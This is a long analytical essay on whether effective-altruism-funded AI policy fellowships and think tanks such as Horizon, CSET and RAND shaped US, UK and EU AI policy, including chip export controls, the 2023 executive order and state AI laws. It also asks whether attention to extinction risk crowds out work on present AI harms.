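Horizon and Open Philanthropy both said that they don't screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. This can be true even though the document is genuine, because a person can be interested in catastrophic risk and still think it very unlikely. But potential applicants could learn from the document what the funder cared about, and an invitation like that can change who applies even if nobody is rejected for their opinions. Advertising on effective altruism's opportunities board can have the same effect.

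Reports about the fellows suggest a mixture of views. A source close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that fellows vary widely in their views of effective altruism and export controls, and that some have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI and against heavy regulation. The source had a reason to defend the programme, but the claim about published essays is easy to check.

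Some people who fear extinction complain that most people at the Horizon Institute for Public Service aren't convinced of existential risk. *Horizon Institute for Public Service is not x-risk-pilled*, a forum post, warns that many in AI safety haven't realised this. The discussion includes a claim that some fellows work against efforts to reduce the risk. The author later added that others had had different experiences with a minority of Horizon people. In *Samin's Shortform*, where the complaint also appeared, someone replied that Horizon doesn't claim to hold the view, that some fellows certainly do and others don't, and that secretly running the programme for believers would be a problem.

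These are impressions from people who know a few fellows each. They are still some evidence, because the people complaining wanted Horizon to recruit more believers and would presumably have noticed if it had. The impressions also fit what Horizon told Politico. But the fellows could have mixed views and still be much more worried than other congressional staff, or the first class could have differed from later ones. An anonymous survey of accepted and rejected applicants would settle most of this cheaply.

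### Pressure to fit in

Programmes can also influence what people work on without changing their beliefs. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, and interviewed 17 of them, about research with human participants, such as interviews and experiments on how people use chatbots. Respondents in every discipline wanted to do more of this research than they did. Technical researchers valued it less, and collaborated less across disciplines, than researchers who study AI's place in society.

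Some interviewees described supervisors who discouraged this kind of work. One PhD student had given up trying to convince an advisor and planned to "shoehorn in" the topics that mattered to the student while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research. The student's public work would then differ from their private priorities because of a career incentive. But by the student's account, the advisor was a standard computer scientist who wanted to improve benchmark scores and achieve AGI. Ordinary academic pressure can therefore produce conformity even when effective altruist donors aren't involved.

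Bo and colleagues argue that AI safety fellowships train junior researchers effectively but "reflect the field's methodological insularity", and suggest adding tracks for research with people. They make this point in their discussion section and didn't compare fellows with anyone else. Money probably also explains much of the insularity. One interviewee said a computational paper costs under $1,000, while another had to abandon a $300,000 study of people using AI. On a scale from 0 to 4, respondents rated lack of time as a barrier at 2.6 and lack of funding at 2.3, but the effect on their careers at only 0.9.

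The people who agreed to an interview were probably more enthusiastic than most about this research, so they may have noticed more resistance to it. The study is also about methods, and someone can learn to prefer benchmarks to interviews without forming any view about extinction.

### What happened to the judges

The best evidence that a privately funded course can change what officials do comes from Henry Manne's economics seminars for federal judges, one of the precedents Open Philanthropy studied. *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2026) measured the seminars' effect on rulings. Conservative foundations and businesses paid for the two-week course, which included a stay at a beachside hotel. Judges appointed by presidents of both parties attended, and Ruth Bader Ginsburg praised it.

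The design works because Manne admitted judges first come, first served rather than choosing them. For about a decade more applied than he could take, so some had to wait for a later session. Ash and colleagues measured how each judge's decisions changed after the course and compared that with the change among fellow judges who attended in other years. Courts also assign cases more or less at random, so judges who had taken the course weren't getting different cases. The data cover about 200,000 appeal cases and a million criminal sentences.

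Afterwards, judges used more economic language in their opinions. They became 16 to 17 percentage points more likely to vote against the federal agencies that regulate labour and the environment, and about 6 points more likely to impose a prison sentence in criminal cases. Their votes in cases unrelated to economics did not become clearly more or less conservative, which suggests that they were applying what they had learned and hadn't just moved to the right.

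Ash and colleagues also separate persuasion from prior agreement. Before the course, judges voted conservatively in 46% of economics cases, which left 54% in which the course could change the vote. Their most cautious estimate is that the course raised the conservative share by 5 percentage points, which is about 9% of the votes it could have changed.

Persuasion would be easy to miss in a selective fellowship. If 80% of fellows feared extinction when they arrived and 85% did when they left, most of the agreement would be due to selection, but the programme would still have persuaded a quarter of those who arrived unconvinced.

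In most versions of the analysis, judges' votes on labour and environmental cases had begun to shift in the three years before they attended the course, so some may have signed up when their views were already changing. The result for these cases also disappears if the analysis gives equal weight to each case instead of each judge's year. The method can measure only the first few years after the course, and it can't show how judges who never attended would have reacted.

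Judges also differ from policy fellows in three relevant ways. They have jobs for life, so they had less reason than Hannah to please a funder, although Republican presidents were more likely to promote those who had attended. Most had no previous connection with the people teaching them economics, whereas many AI fellows have read the main arguments before they apply, which leaves less for a programme to teach them. Fellows can only advise and don't have a judge's power to decide cases.

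Manne invited liberal as well as conservative economists to teach the judges' course, and the material was mainstream. But one regular instructor recalled that the liberals got topics like supply and demand, on which their politics hardly mattered. This is relevant to any programme that promises balance. Horizon, for example, could give fellows a fair introduction to the debates about AI and still influence them by choosing which debates to cover.

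## Whether people from the network changed policy

An adviser without the power to decide anything may still change what a government does, but working in the right office doesn't prove that she did. Suppose Hannah's host is a senator who introduces a bill on AI chips. Critics of her fellowship might give her the credit, and so might its fundraisers, when the senator had wanted the bill for years and only asked her to check the technical definitions. A convincing case for influence needs four things:

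1. Someone in the network made the proposal before the government took it up.
2. That person, or an ally, could reach the people deciding while the decision was still open.
3. The result resembles the proposal in its details as well as its subject.
4. There is some reason to think it wouldn't have happened anyway.

No one can observe what would have happened in 2022 without CSET, so judging the last condition always takes some guesswork. It helps to ask who else wanted the same policy and whether they had a plan ready.

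### The chip controls of 2022

From October 2022, companies needed a licence to sell China the most powerful AI chips or the equipment for making advanced chips, and the Commerce Department would normally refuse one. These controls are the network's best-documented success. At CSET, which Jason Matheny then led, Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan co-wrote reports urging the United States and its allies to tighten their control of chips and chipmaking equipment. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up, recommended export controls in 2021. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), which draws on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, quotes Gregory Allen of the think tank CSIS calling CSET and the commission the two most influential bodies outside government on the subject. The two overlapped, since Matheny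 was also one of the commissioners.

By 2021 all four CSET people had joined the Biden administration, as had Chris McGuire, who had led research at the commission. Buchanan came on loan from Georgetown, an arrangement that has drawn criticism. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, Buchanan recalls a small group who were convinced that AI depended on computing power but couldn't yet prove it. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, listened to them while most of the White House was busy with Covid, Afghanistan and Ukraine. Former officials describe Chhabra as a key architect of the policy who got several departments to cooperate. Matheny's role is less clear. He hired Buchanan but left the White House four months before the rule came out.

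There is evidence of the proposal, the access and the match, but it's less clear that the controls depended on people from the network, because some new restriction on Chinese chipmaking was probably coming whoever worked in the White House. Trump's first administration had restricted sales to Huawei in 2019, and in 2020 it extended US rules to goods made abroad with American technology. Chhabra himself dates the break with China to that period in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*. Biden's team had instructions to start work on chipmaking equipment as early as the transition, and Republicans in Congress wanted even stricter rules. In August 2022 China fired missiles into the sea around Taiwan after Nancy Pelosi's visit, which made officials more eager to act quickly.

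That is harder to say about the AI chips themselves. Doug O'Laughlin, who runs the consultancy SemiAnalysis, called the complete stop to those sales one of the biggest surprises. The White House also acted before ChatGPT made most politicians care about AI. Buchanan had argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2020 that policymakers should worry less about data and more about computing power, and few others who thought so worked in the White House. There is therefore strong evidence of influence, mainly on the decision to include AI chips and on the timing.

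Fear of extinction played little part in the policy, at least openly. CSIS's *A Seismic Shift* describes the policy's targets as chips with potential military uses, supercomputers and advanced chipmaking. Buchanan says the controls "don't need AGI assumptions", and that officials justified them by citing concerns such as nuclear weapons and codebreaking. Dean Ball, a lead writer of Trump's AI plan, thinks even the military argument is a comforting story and that the real aim is economic competition. On any of these accounts, donor-funded experts changed policy by bringing a workable plan to officials who already worried about China.

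The controls remain, but with exceptions. In August 2025 the second Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China in exchange for 15% of the revenue. In January 2026 it formally allowed sales of the stronger H200 under conditions that included outside review (Newsmax, *GOP Rift*, 2026). It has since tightened the rules for overseas data centres, and some shipments to them have needed a licence since 19 November if the centres supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, 2026).

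### The diffusion rule

A week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued a much broader rule controlling sales of AI chips worldwide. Officials feared that China was getting chips through third countries such as the United Arab Emirates. Chhabra and Buchanan were still in the White House. On the day the rule came out, Allen described it in CSIS's *AI Diffusion Framework* as an emergency tool from people who thought it very important that America reach transformative AI before China. That view is much closer to the network's distinctive beliefs than anything in the official case for the 2022 controls.

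Nvidia attacked the rule as a "regulatory morass", and many in the new administration thought it would stop American companies from selling chips abroad. David Sacks wrote in May 2025 that it had to go, and five days later the Commerce Department announced that it had rescinded it. (Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Trump rescinded "the rule restricting chip exports", which is true only of this one.)

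The same experts had good access both times. In 2022 they were helping with a policy both parties wanted, whereas the diffusion rule restricted sales even to friendly countries and lost its White House defenders within a week. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but they suggest that access is more useful for getting a rule issued than for keeping one in force.

### RAND and the 2023 executive order

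Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered AI's effects on workers, privacy and civil rights as well as safety. RAND, which Matheny was running by then, contributed to the order's safety provisions, though people disagree about how much.

Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, cited in a letter a Politico report that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). RAND's spokesperson had described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. According to the Washington Examiner, Matheny told an internal meeting the week before the order that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action". RAND later told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order, which is consistent with his statement if his staff did the work.

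A think tank that writes up what the White House has already decided hasn't influenced much. According to Liberty Nation, an AI researcher told Politico that RAND had been the "initial recommender" of key provisions, which is a stronger charge because it would mean the ideas came from RAND.

RAND's public testimony supports the stronger charge for at least one provision. In June, Matheny (2023) suggested in *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that companies report any training run that uses more than 10²⁶ operations, the total number of calculations used to train a model. Four months later, the Executive Office of the President's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) set the same reporting threshold.

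Cruz went further and wrote that the order included all six recommendations that RAND's Jeff Alstott had made to a Senate subcommittee that September. A comparison of the order with Alstott (2023), in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, doesn't support his claim.

| What Alstott proposed | What the order did |
|---|---|
| Operators of large computing clusters must report them, secure them and check who runs very large jobs on them | Required reports on clusters; planned identity checks only for foreign customers |
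| Developers of the largest models must protect them from theft | Required developers to report their security measures, with no minimum standard |
| Independent assessors review these models, and unsafe ones can be held back | Required developers to report their own test results, with no power to hold a model back |
| A safe harbour lets companies and government share safety problems | Created no general safe harbour |
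| Gene-synthesis companies must check their customers | Encouraged checks, and told agencies to make researchers they fund buy from companies that follow the guidance |
| Companies must screen synthetic genetic material above a set length, such as 50 base pairs | Encouraged screening through the same guidance, with no set length |

The order addressed five of Alstott's six subjects but adopted none of the proposals in full. Where the proposals would have required AI companies to be safe, the order mostly required them to report. It left out the most demanding proposal, an outside review that could delay a release. It also set a higher threshold for reporting computing clusters. Matheny's example of a cluster worth reporting had more than 1,000 AI chips, and Alstott's had more than 10,000. The order's threshold of 10²⁰ operations a second equals roughly 50,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips,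 depending on the precision of the arithmetic. The order also set a lower reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological data, which neither man mentioned in his testimony.

Like RAND, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2023) proposed in July 2023 that the government track the data centres able to train advanced models, set cybersecurity standards for them and make them check their customers. This suggests that others might have pushed for these measures without RAND, though perhaps not without the same donors, because CNAS had also received several grants from Open Philanthropy. The White House got seven AI companies to accept voluntary safety commitments that month, and it would almost certainly have issued some kind of order without RAND. There is good evidence that RAND influenced particular safety provisions, but poor evidence that it caused the order.

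In April 2024 two RAND researchers warned that a new president could overturn the order containing those provisions, and suggested that Congress consider something more permanent. Congress didn't pass a replacement, and Trump repealed the order on his first day back in office. The Center for American Progress published *CAP's Alondra Nelson Condemns Dangerous Repeal of AI Executive Order* the same day.

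### A licence to build powerful AI

Alstott had earlier proposed something much stronger. On 19 April 2023 he emailed a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI to several people in the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations set up by eBay's founder. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. According to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, he added that it was "not a RAND report" and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said this was because the plan wasn't final.

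That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework that would have required licences for advanced AI. Blumenthal's office had a Horizon fellow who had come straight from OpenAI, and his spokesperson wouldn't say whether the fellow was working on the idea. But Sam Altman had asked for licences in May at a public hearing that Blumenthal chaired, so the senator didn't need a private memo or a fellow to hear about licensing. To show that Alstott's plan mattered, someone would have to compare its text with the framework or find one of the 40 staffers who used it.

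Not everyone in the network supported licensing. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed it because it "looks like picking winners". Politico counts Matheny among those who recommended licensing to the House Science Committee, but in his written testimony he asked for reporting, risk assessments and tests and didn't propose a licence.

Congress never enacted the framework, so even if Alstott inspired it, it didn't change the law. His Senate testimony may have had more effect on how worried senators were. Mitt Romney said it and other testimony "underscored the fright that exists in my soul", although "underscored" suggests he was already frightened. The following April, Romney and three colleagues published their own framework for preventing extreme risks from AI, which didn't become law either.

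In spring 2026, an administration that disliked the network revived the idea of government approval. The White House was considering an order that would require companies to get approval before releasing a model. Encode reported that Kevin Hassett, Trump's economic adviser, said AI systems might have to be proven safe first, "just like an FDA drug". Fortune's *Trump's AI policy team is on the cusp of implementing many Biden-era* (2026) called the change a "head-spinning policy pirouette". Alarm over Anthropic's Mythos seems to have been the main cause.

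Others helped Sacks get that order weakened. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reports that Mark Zuckerberg also lobbied Trump not to sign it, and the Revolving Door Project, a critic of corporate influence, says Elon Musk did too. An expert quoted in IST's *Rapid Reaction* thought even the weaker version gave security agencies visibility into the models that they had long lacked. The government has also used other means to hold a model back. According to the Brennan Center, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Fable 5, citing national security.

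This episode weakens the claim that, without the donors, nobody would consider checking models before release. Officials with no sympathy for effective altruism began considering it within weeks after a model frightened them.

### The GAIN AI Act

The clearest suggestion that a Horizon fellow influenced a bill concerns the GAIN AI Act, which Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced in August 2025. The bill would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China and some other countries. Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* explains that this was a right of first refusal, so exports could go ahead if no American buyer wanted the chips. Sellers would also have had to show that they weren't giving foreign customers a better price.

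Banks had hosted a Horizon fellow. The Washington Examiner asked his office whether the fellow had helped shape the bill and got no answer. While the fellow was there, the office also worked with Senator Elizabeth Warren's staff on letters about Nvidia's dealings with China. Horizon's profiles describe two other fellows who worked on export controls, one at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and one at the Commerce Department bureau that enforces them.

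This is evidence of access and a shared interest. It is possible that Banks's fellow influenced the bill, but this is unproven. Nobody has produced a memo, a draft or an earlier proposal by the fellow, and an office's silence is no substitute for one. Banks was also a leading China hawk, so he had his own reasons to put American buyers first. A policy lead at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, described the bill as "America First, for AI", which fairly sums up why a Trump ally might like it.

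The Senate passed the measure that October as part of its annual defence bill, but it was dropped in negotiations with the House. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia led the lobbying against it, with White House support. Banks says the company spent $5 million.

Banks and Warren now sponsor the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress more say over exports of advanced chips. The House version would give Congress 30 days to block certain licences. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that the committee voted 42 to 2 for it that January. Sacks shared a post claiming that former Obama and Biden staffers and Republican opponents of Trump were orchestrating the bill. The best-documented help with drafting, however, came from Sacks's own side. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Mast,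 said his revised text drew partly on technical help from the Trump administration.

On 3 December 2026 the sponsors of the Overwatch Act secured the last lawmaker's approval they needed to include it in this year's defence bill, along with one measure against chip smuggling and another to make allies stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. Congress hasn't yet voted on the final package. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) attributes the momentum to the Democrats' election victory and to a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive and alleged Chinese espionage, which Beijing denies. A fellow drafting the bill couldn't have brought about either the victory or the scandal.

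### Britain and the European Union

Politico wrote in October 2023 that researchers affiliated with effective altruism "largely dominate" Britain's efforts to regulate advanced AI. The best evidence for this is that a government taskforce changed its purpose. In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for the taskforce to help the country build and adopt AI safely. By September it had become the Frontier AI Taskforce, whose main job was to examine the risks of the most advanced models.

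Several people around the taskforce came from the network. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whose nonprofit started the team that became METR, sat on its advisory board. Jade Leung, who had helped found GovAI and then worked at OpenAI, joined that autumn and later became chief technology officer. But the chair, Ian Hogarth, was a technology investor who had publicly warned about a race to "God-like AI" before the government appointed him. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, wanted Britain to lead on AI and had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in May. The network probably had more influence on what the taskforce studied and whom it hired than on Sunak's decision to act, though no evidence here is as specific as RAND's drafts.

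In November 2023 Sunak hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a non-binding declaration warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from advanced AI. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, survived a change of government, and is now called the AI Security Institute.

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, regulated AI mainly according to its use, such as hiring or policing. It had no separate rules for models that can do many different things. That August, the Future of Life Institute urged the EU to cover "general-purpose AI", and legislators gradually added rules for it. The final Act requires developers of these models to document them. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk", so its developer must also test it, secure it and report serious incidents. These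 duties began to apply in August 2025, and under the Act the Commission can enforce them from August 2026.

The institute made its proposal early, and the law broadly matches it. But ChatGPT was released halfway through the negotiations, and legislators could hardly have ignored it. In April 2023 Timnit Gebru and other AI-ethics researchers, including some of the network's fiercest critics, also publicly called on the EU to cover general-purpose models, which makes it difficult to credit the network with the result. The institute plausibly helped to get these models onto the agenda before ChatGPT, but its effect on the final rules is unknown.

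### Agendas and drafts

Influence is easiest to trace in detailed drafting, because a number like 10²⁶ can be followed from one document to another. That drafting mattered most when officials had already decided to act and needed someone to work out how. RAND could help write a reporting rule for a White House that wanted an AI order, but it couldn't get the same White House to adopt independent reviews with the power to delay a model. Alstott's licensing plan made no progress in Congress.

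Influence over the agenda is harder to prove but has probably lasted longer. People at CSET and RAND spent years arguing that governments should pay attention to computing power, since chips are easier to count than algorithms. Trump repealed Biden's order, but California used the same 10²⁶ threshold in its 2025 law on advanced AI, and the EU uses a similar measure. Members of Congress with no interest in effective altruism now argue about which chips China may buy. Some of this would have happened anyway, because computing power is easy to measure and Nvidia became one of the world's most valuable companies. But the network's experts were making the case before most politicians had heard it.

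Most of the people in the stronger cases were already senior. Matheny had run a government research agency, and Buchanan and Chhabra had published on their subjects before they entered the White House. The evidence of influence is weakest for the two bills that reporters have tied to Horizon fellows, Blumenthal's and Banks's. A junior fellow may be useful to her office without changing its positions, and a donor who wants to influence policy soon would probably do better to fund an established expert. The fellowships could still matter more later, because both of the fellows whose profiles mention export controls received offers to stay in government, and in ten years they may be choosing which proposals to consider.

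## Whether attention to extinction risk crowds out present harms

Many critics of the network say talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, told readers to stop "talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Britain's House of Lords has said apocalyptic fears mustn't distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

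The crowding-out claim is that some of the attention, legislative time or money now devoted to extinction risk would otherwise have gone to bias, privacy, labour or misinformation. Showing that extinction risk gets much more than bias does isn't enough to establish this, because a senator who dropped her bill on superintelligence might turn to farm subsidies instead. The effect may also differ among the three resources, since people can worry about two problems at once, while a donor can't give the same dollar to both.

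In one version of the argument, talk of extinction increases hype and investment in AI, which then draws people away from today's harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each step and suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT brought in the investment and the faster development made people more afraid.

### Public attention

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. Two experiments took place in the United States, and one was split between the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New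 York Times* so that they differed in subject but not tone. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, and how much they would matter.

The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential disaster by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which fits the distraction claim, but the difference just missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses. In the third and largest experiment, their rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. People also thought AI was more likely to cause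 immediate harms than existential ones.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, but not much evidence about legislators. Participants could give every danger a high score, but a committee chair has to choose which bill gets a hearing. Participants also read five headlines once, while a congressional office may hear from the same advisers for years. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review that covers the experiments, also treats the effect on institutions' agendas and funding as unresolved by them.

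News coverage doesn't seem to be mostly about extinction either. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used a language model to extract 47,731 negative effects of AI from English-language articles in 27 countries. Societal risks were the most common of six categories, and existential risks came fifth, ahead of environmental risks. But because of paywalls and missing pages, Allaham and colleagues couldn't get the text of about three-quarters of the articles they had selected, so some large newspapers may be missing. Their sample ends in October 2024, almost two years before Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic.

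Fear of extinction may even help other causes. In November 2026, ballot measures against data centres passed less than two months after Coxon's resignation made AI a bigger issue for voters. But anger about data centres was already growing, so the measures might have passed anyway.

### Congress's "one shot"

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who helped write the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, has argued that Congress gets "one shot" at technology law. If he is right, a law aimed at catastrophe could use up Congress's only chance for years to address bias. Critics had some reason to expect such a law in 2023. Fortune (2023), summarising Politico's investigation, reported that Chuck Schumer's three main allies on AI legislation, Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a fellow funded by Open Philanthropy working on AI or a closely related issue.

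Venkatasubramanian's premise has held up well. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage* counts only one federal law from 2023 to 2025 that affects private AI companies, and a selective tracker from the law firm Steptoe (2026) still listed no other in August 2026. But that law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, addresses a present harm by making it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. Congress may next pass the limits on chip sales to China in this year's defence bill, which do not address bias and do not openly address extinction risk.

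Proposals give the critics a little more support. In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 684 enacted and proposed federal documents on AI from January 2020 to January 2026. The documents covered system security, robustness and governance failures more often than most socioeconomic and environmental risks. This is limited evidence that present harms are neglected, because a system that breaks or leaks data is also a present problem, and the collection leaves out most general laws, such as civil rights laws, that apply to AI without mentioning it.

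### What the states passed

States pass many more AI laws than Congress does, so counting state laws is more informative. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Enacted AI Legislation* (2026) lists 26 laws, including one federal law and one from New York City.

| Main subject | 2023–24 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 0 | 5 |
| Transparency about generative AI | 4 | 1 |
| Health | 0 | 4 |
| Government use and liability | 0 | 3 |
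| Data privacy | 2 | 1 |
| Frontier (most advanced) models | 0 | 2 |
| Employment | 2 | 0 |
| Synthetic content | 0 | 1 |
| High-risk AI, such as hiring systems | 1 | 0 |

Only the two frontier laws, in California and New York, are mainly about catastrophe, and they would make up a smaller share of a wider count. MultiState's *Deepfake Legislation in 2025 Dominates State AI Bills Signed into Law* (2025) found that 301 of the 1,080 state AI bills introduced that year concerned deepfakes, and that 68 of those became law.

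The bills states considered show a similar pattern. About 8% of the bills tracked in the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025* (2025) concerned AI safety or frontier models, compared with 21% that concerned high-risk automated decisions or employment.

Work on catastrophic risk hasn't stopped work on present harms, at least in large state legislatures. States had passed another 109 AI laws by 1 July 2026 (Brennen 2026, *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*). Fourteen regulated companion chatbots and at least six restricted health insurers' use of AI. On frontier models, Illinois legislators had passed a safety bill and Connecticut had enacted protection for whistleblowers. California and New York, the two states that passed frontier laws in 2025, also passed companion chatbot laws that year and strengthened their rules on chatbots and children in autumn 2026.

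Bias is the exception. Brennen describes a "near total collapse" of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination in 2026. Colorado passed the best-known such law in 2024, then replaced it in May 2026 with a weaker one based mainly on giving people notice. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department had both sued over the original. In December 2025, Trump had ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws, while signalling that rules on child safety and data centres could stand.

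So rules against bias lost ground mainly because xAI and the administration attacked them. As an AI developer, xAI had a commercial reason to oppose the law, although a critic could point out that Musk, an early donor to AI safety research, has warned about extinction for years. Narrower rules have done better. Epstein Becker Green, a law firm, finds that states are moving from rules that job applicants be told about AI to rules that require audits and active steps against discrimination.

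Enthusiasm for AI may draw more attention away from present harms than fear of extinction does. *Regulating AI* (2026) examined reports on AI from state committees and found that 30 states discussed its benefits for government services, while 21 discussed the risks. In health, 23 states discussed benefits and 17 discussed risks. The risks the committees raised included data privacy, misuse and lost jobs.

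### How a catastrophe law could still do it

State legislatures are an imperfect test of an argument about Congress. A federal law on catastrophic risk could also directly weaken protection against present harms by overriding state laws. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would regulate developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the version introduced in July would stop states from imposing their own requirements on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

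Even that version keeps state rules for businesses that use AI, protections for children, and laws that apply to everyone. Most of the laws in the table would probably remain in force, though a court that read "developer" broadly could weaken some privacy and civil rights protections. In November Trahan proposed letting states keep any law stricter than the federal one. The main safety groups have also allied with unions and child-safety campaigners to defend state laws, which is the opposite of what the displacement claim predicts.

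Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, told a December panel that states should handle children's safety, deepfakes and fraud while the federal government deals with catastrophes that cross state lines (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This would give Congress more time for catastrophic risks without taking any time from the states. It would disadvantage people in states that pass nothing, and by July 2026 only 29 states had enacted an AI law that year.

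The new Congress will be a better test than the last one. The law firm Crowell & Moring forecasts in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) that the Democratic majorities will probably press for laws on workers and civil rights as well as frontier models and data centres. If Congress passes the FRONTIER Act and then treats AI as dealt with, Venkatasubramanian will have been right. But bills also stall for reasons other than lack of time. The House passed a package on children's online safety in June 2026, and PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reports that its future was unclear because the Senate had different versions of some measures.

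Congress can also make more time for AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a new AI caucus of more than two dozen House members and a proposal for a special committee. The fellowships also add staff. If Hannah spends the spring on a bill about frontier AI, she can't spend that time on hiring software, but without the donors her senator might have had nobody working on AI.

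### Whose money would it have been?

Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna probably wouldn't have spent their AI money on bias or privacy if they had never worried about advanced AI. They look for large problems that few others fund, and most of their giving has gone to global health, so they would more likely have bought malaria nets than audits of hiring software. Their AI grants may well displace other giving, but the people who lose are more likely to be poor families abroad than Americans whom an algorithm treats unfairly.

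This guess about two people's choices could be wrong. Few donors were funding work on algorithmic bias in 2015 either, so the couple might have funded it if they had judged the problem to be larger.

Other foundations have meanwhile increased their funding for work on AI's effects on society. In November 2023 ten of them, including Ford and MacArthur, announced more than $200 million for AI that serves the public interest. In October 2025 a similar group started Humanity AI, which plans to spend $500 million over five years on subjects including democracy, education and work. That averages $100 million a year, less than a fifth of what Manifund counted for AI safety in 2025, although the average leaves out the foundations' other grants. The growth makes it unlikely that extinction work took existing money away from work on present harms, but these foundations might have given even more if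 extinction had been less prominent.

Work on extinction risk more plausibly displaces work on present harms where a university or public agency divides a fixed budget. If the National Science Foundation pays for an AI safety programme with money it would have spent on other computer science, researchers who study bias may lose funding, depending on whether the agency counts their work as safety.

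### Why the label matters

Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the field of AI safety too often leaves out bias, privacy and misinformation, and their evidence is a set of definitions. The Alignment Forum, a website for safety researchers, says it exists mainly because powerful AI may pose the greatest risk civilisation has ever faced. An influential technical paper defines the field by its "emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". Others, including CSET and the US government's AI Safety Institute, define it more broadly. Harding and Kirk-Giannini chose their examples and didn't count how often each definition is used, so the examples show that the narrow usage is common among prominent people and groups but not how common it is overall.

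A narrow "AI safety" label can affect careers even if the public is as worried about bias as before. The label influences whom legislators invite when they want an AI safety expert, which papers conferences accept, and which researchers can apply for "AI safety" grants. Someone who studies discrimination in hiring software may never see an advert for a job she could do well.

In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. That decision affected which researchers a well-funded public body would hire. There is no sign that donors asked for it.

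Harding and Kirk-Giannini also describe how identical work can be labelled differently. Suppose two teams run the same experiments on a current model, but only one says that the results will help control future, more dangerous systems. Under the narrow definition, only that team has done safety research. Teams that already believe in the danger are the most likely to make this connection, so the label favours them. The label may also hide useful overlaps between problems. A language model can produce both hate speech and instructions for a bomb because both were in its training data, so people studying one problem could learn from those studying the other.

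Harding and Kirk-Giannini recommend that companies stop keeping separate ethics and safety teams, and that safety funders consider research that doesn't mention catastrophe. One objection is that a broader field would spend less on preventing the worst outcomes. They reply that work on preventing those outcomes would still get funded wherever it reduced the most harm. They suspect that it often wouldn't reduce the most harm, but they don't compare it with other work, and someone who thinks extinction is likely this century would expect the opposite.

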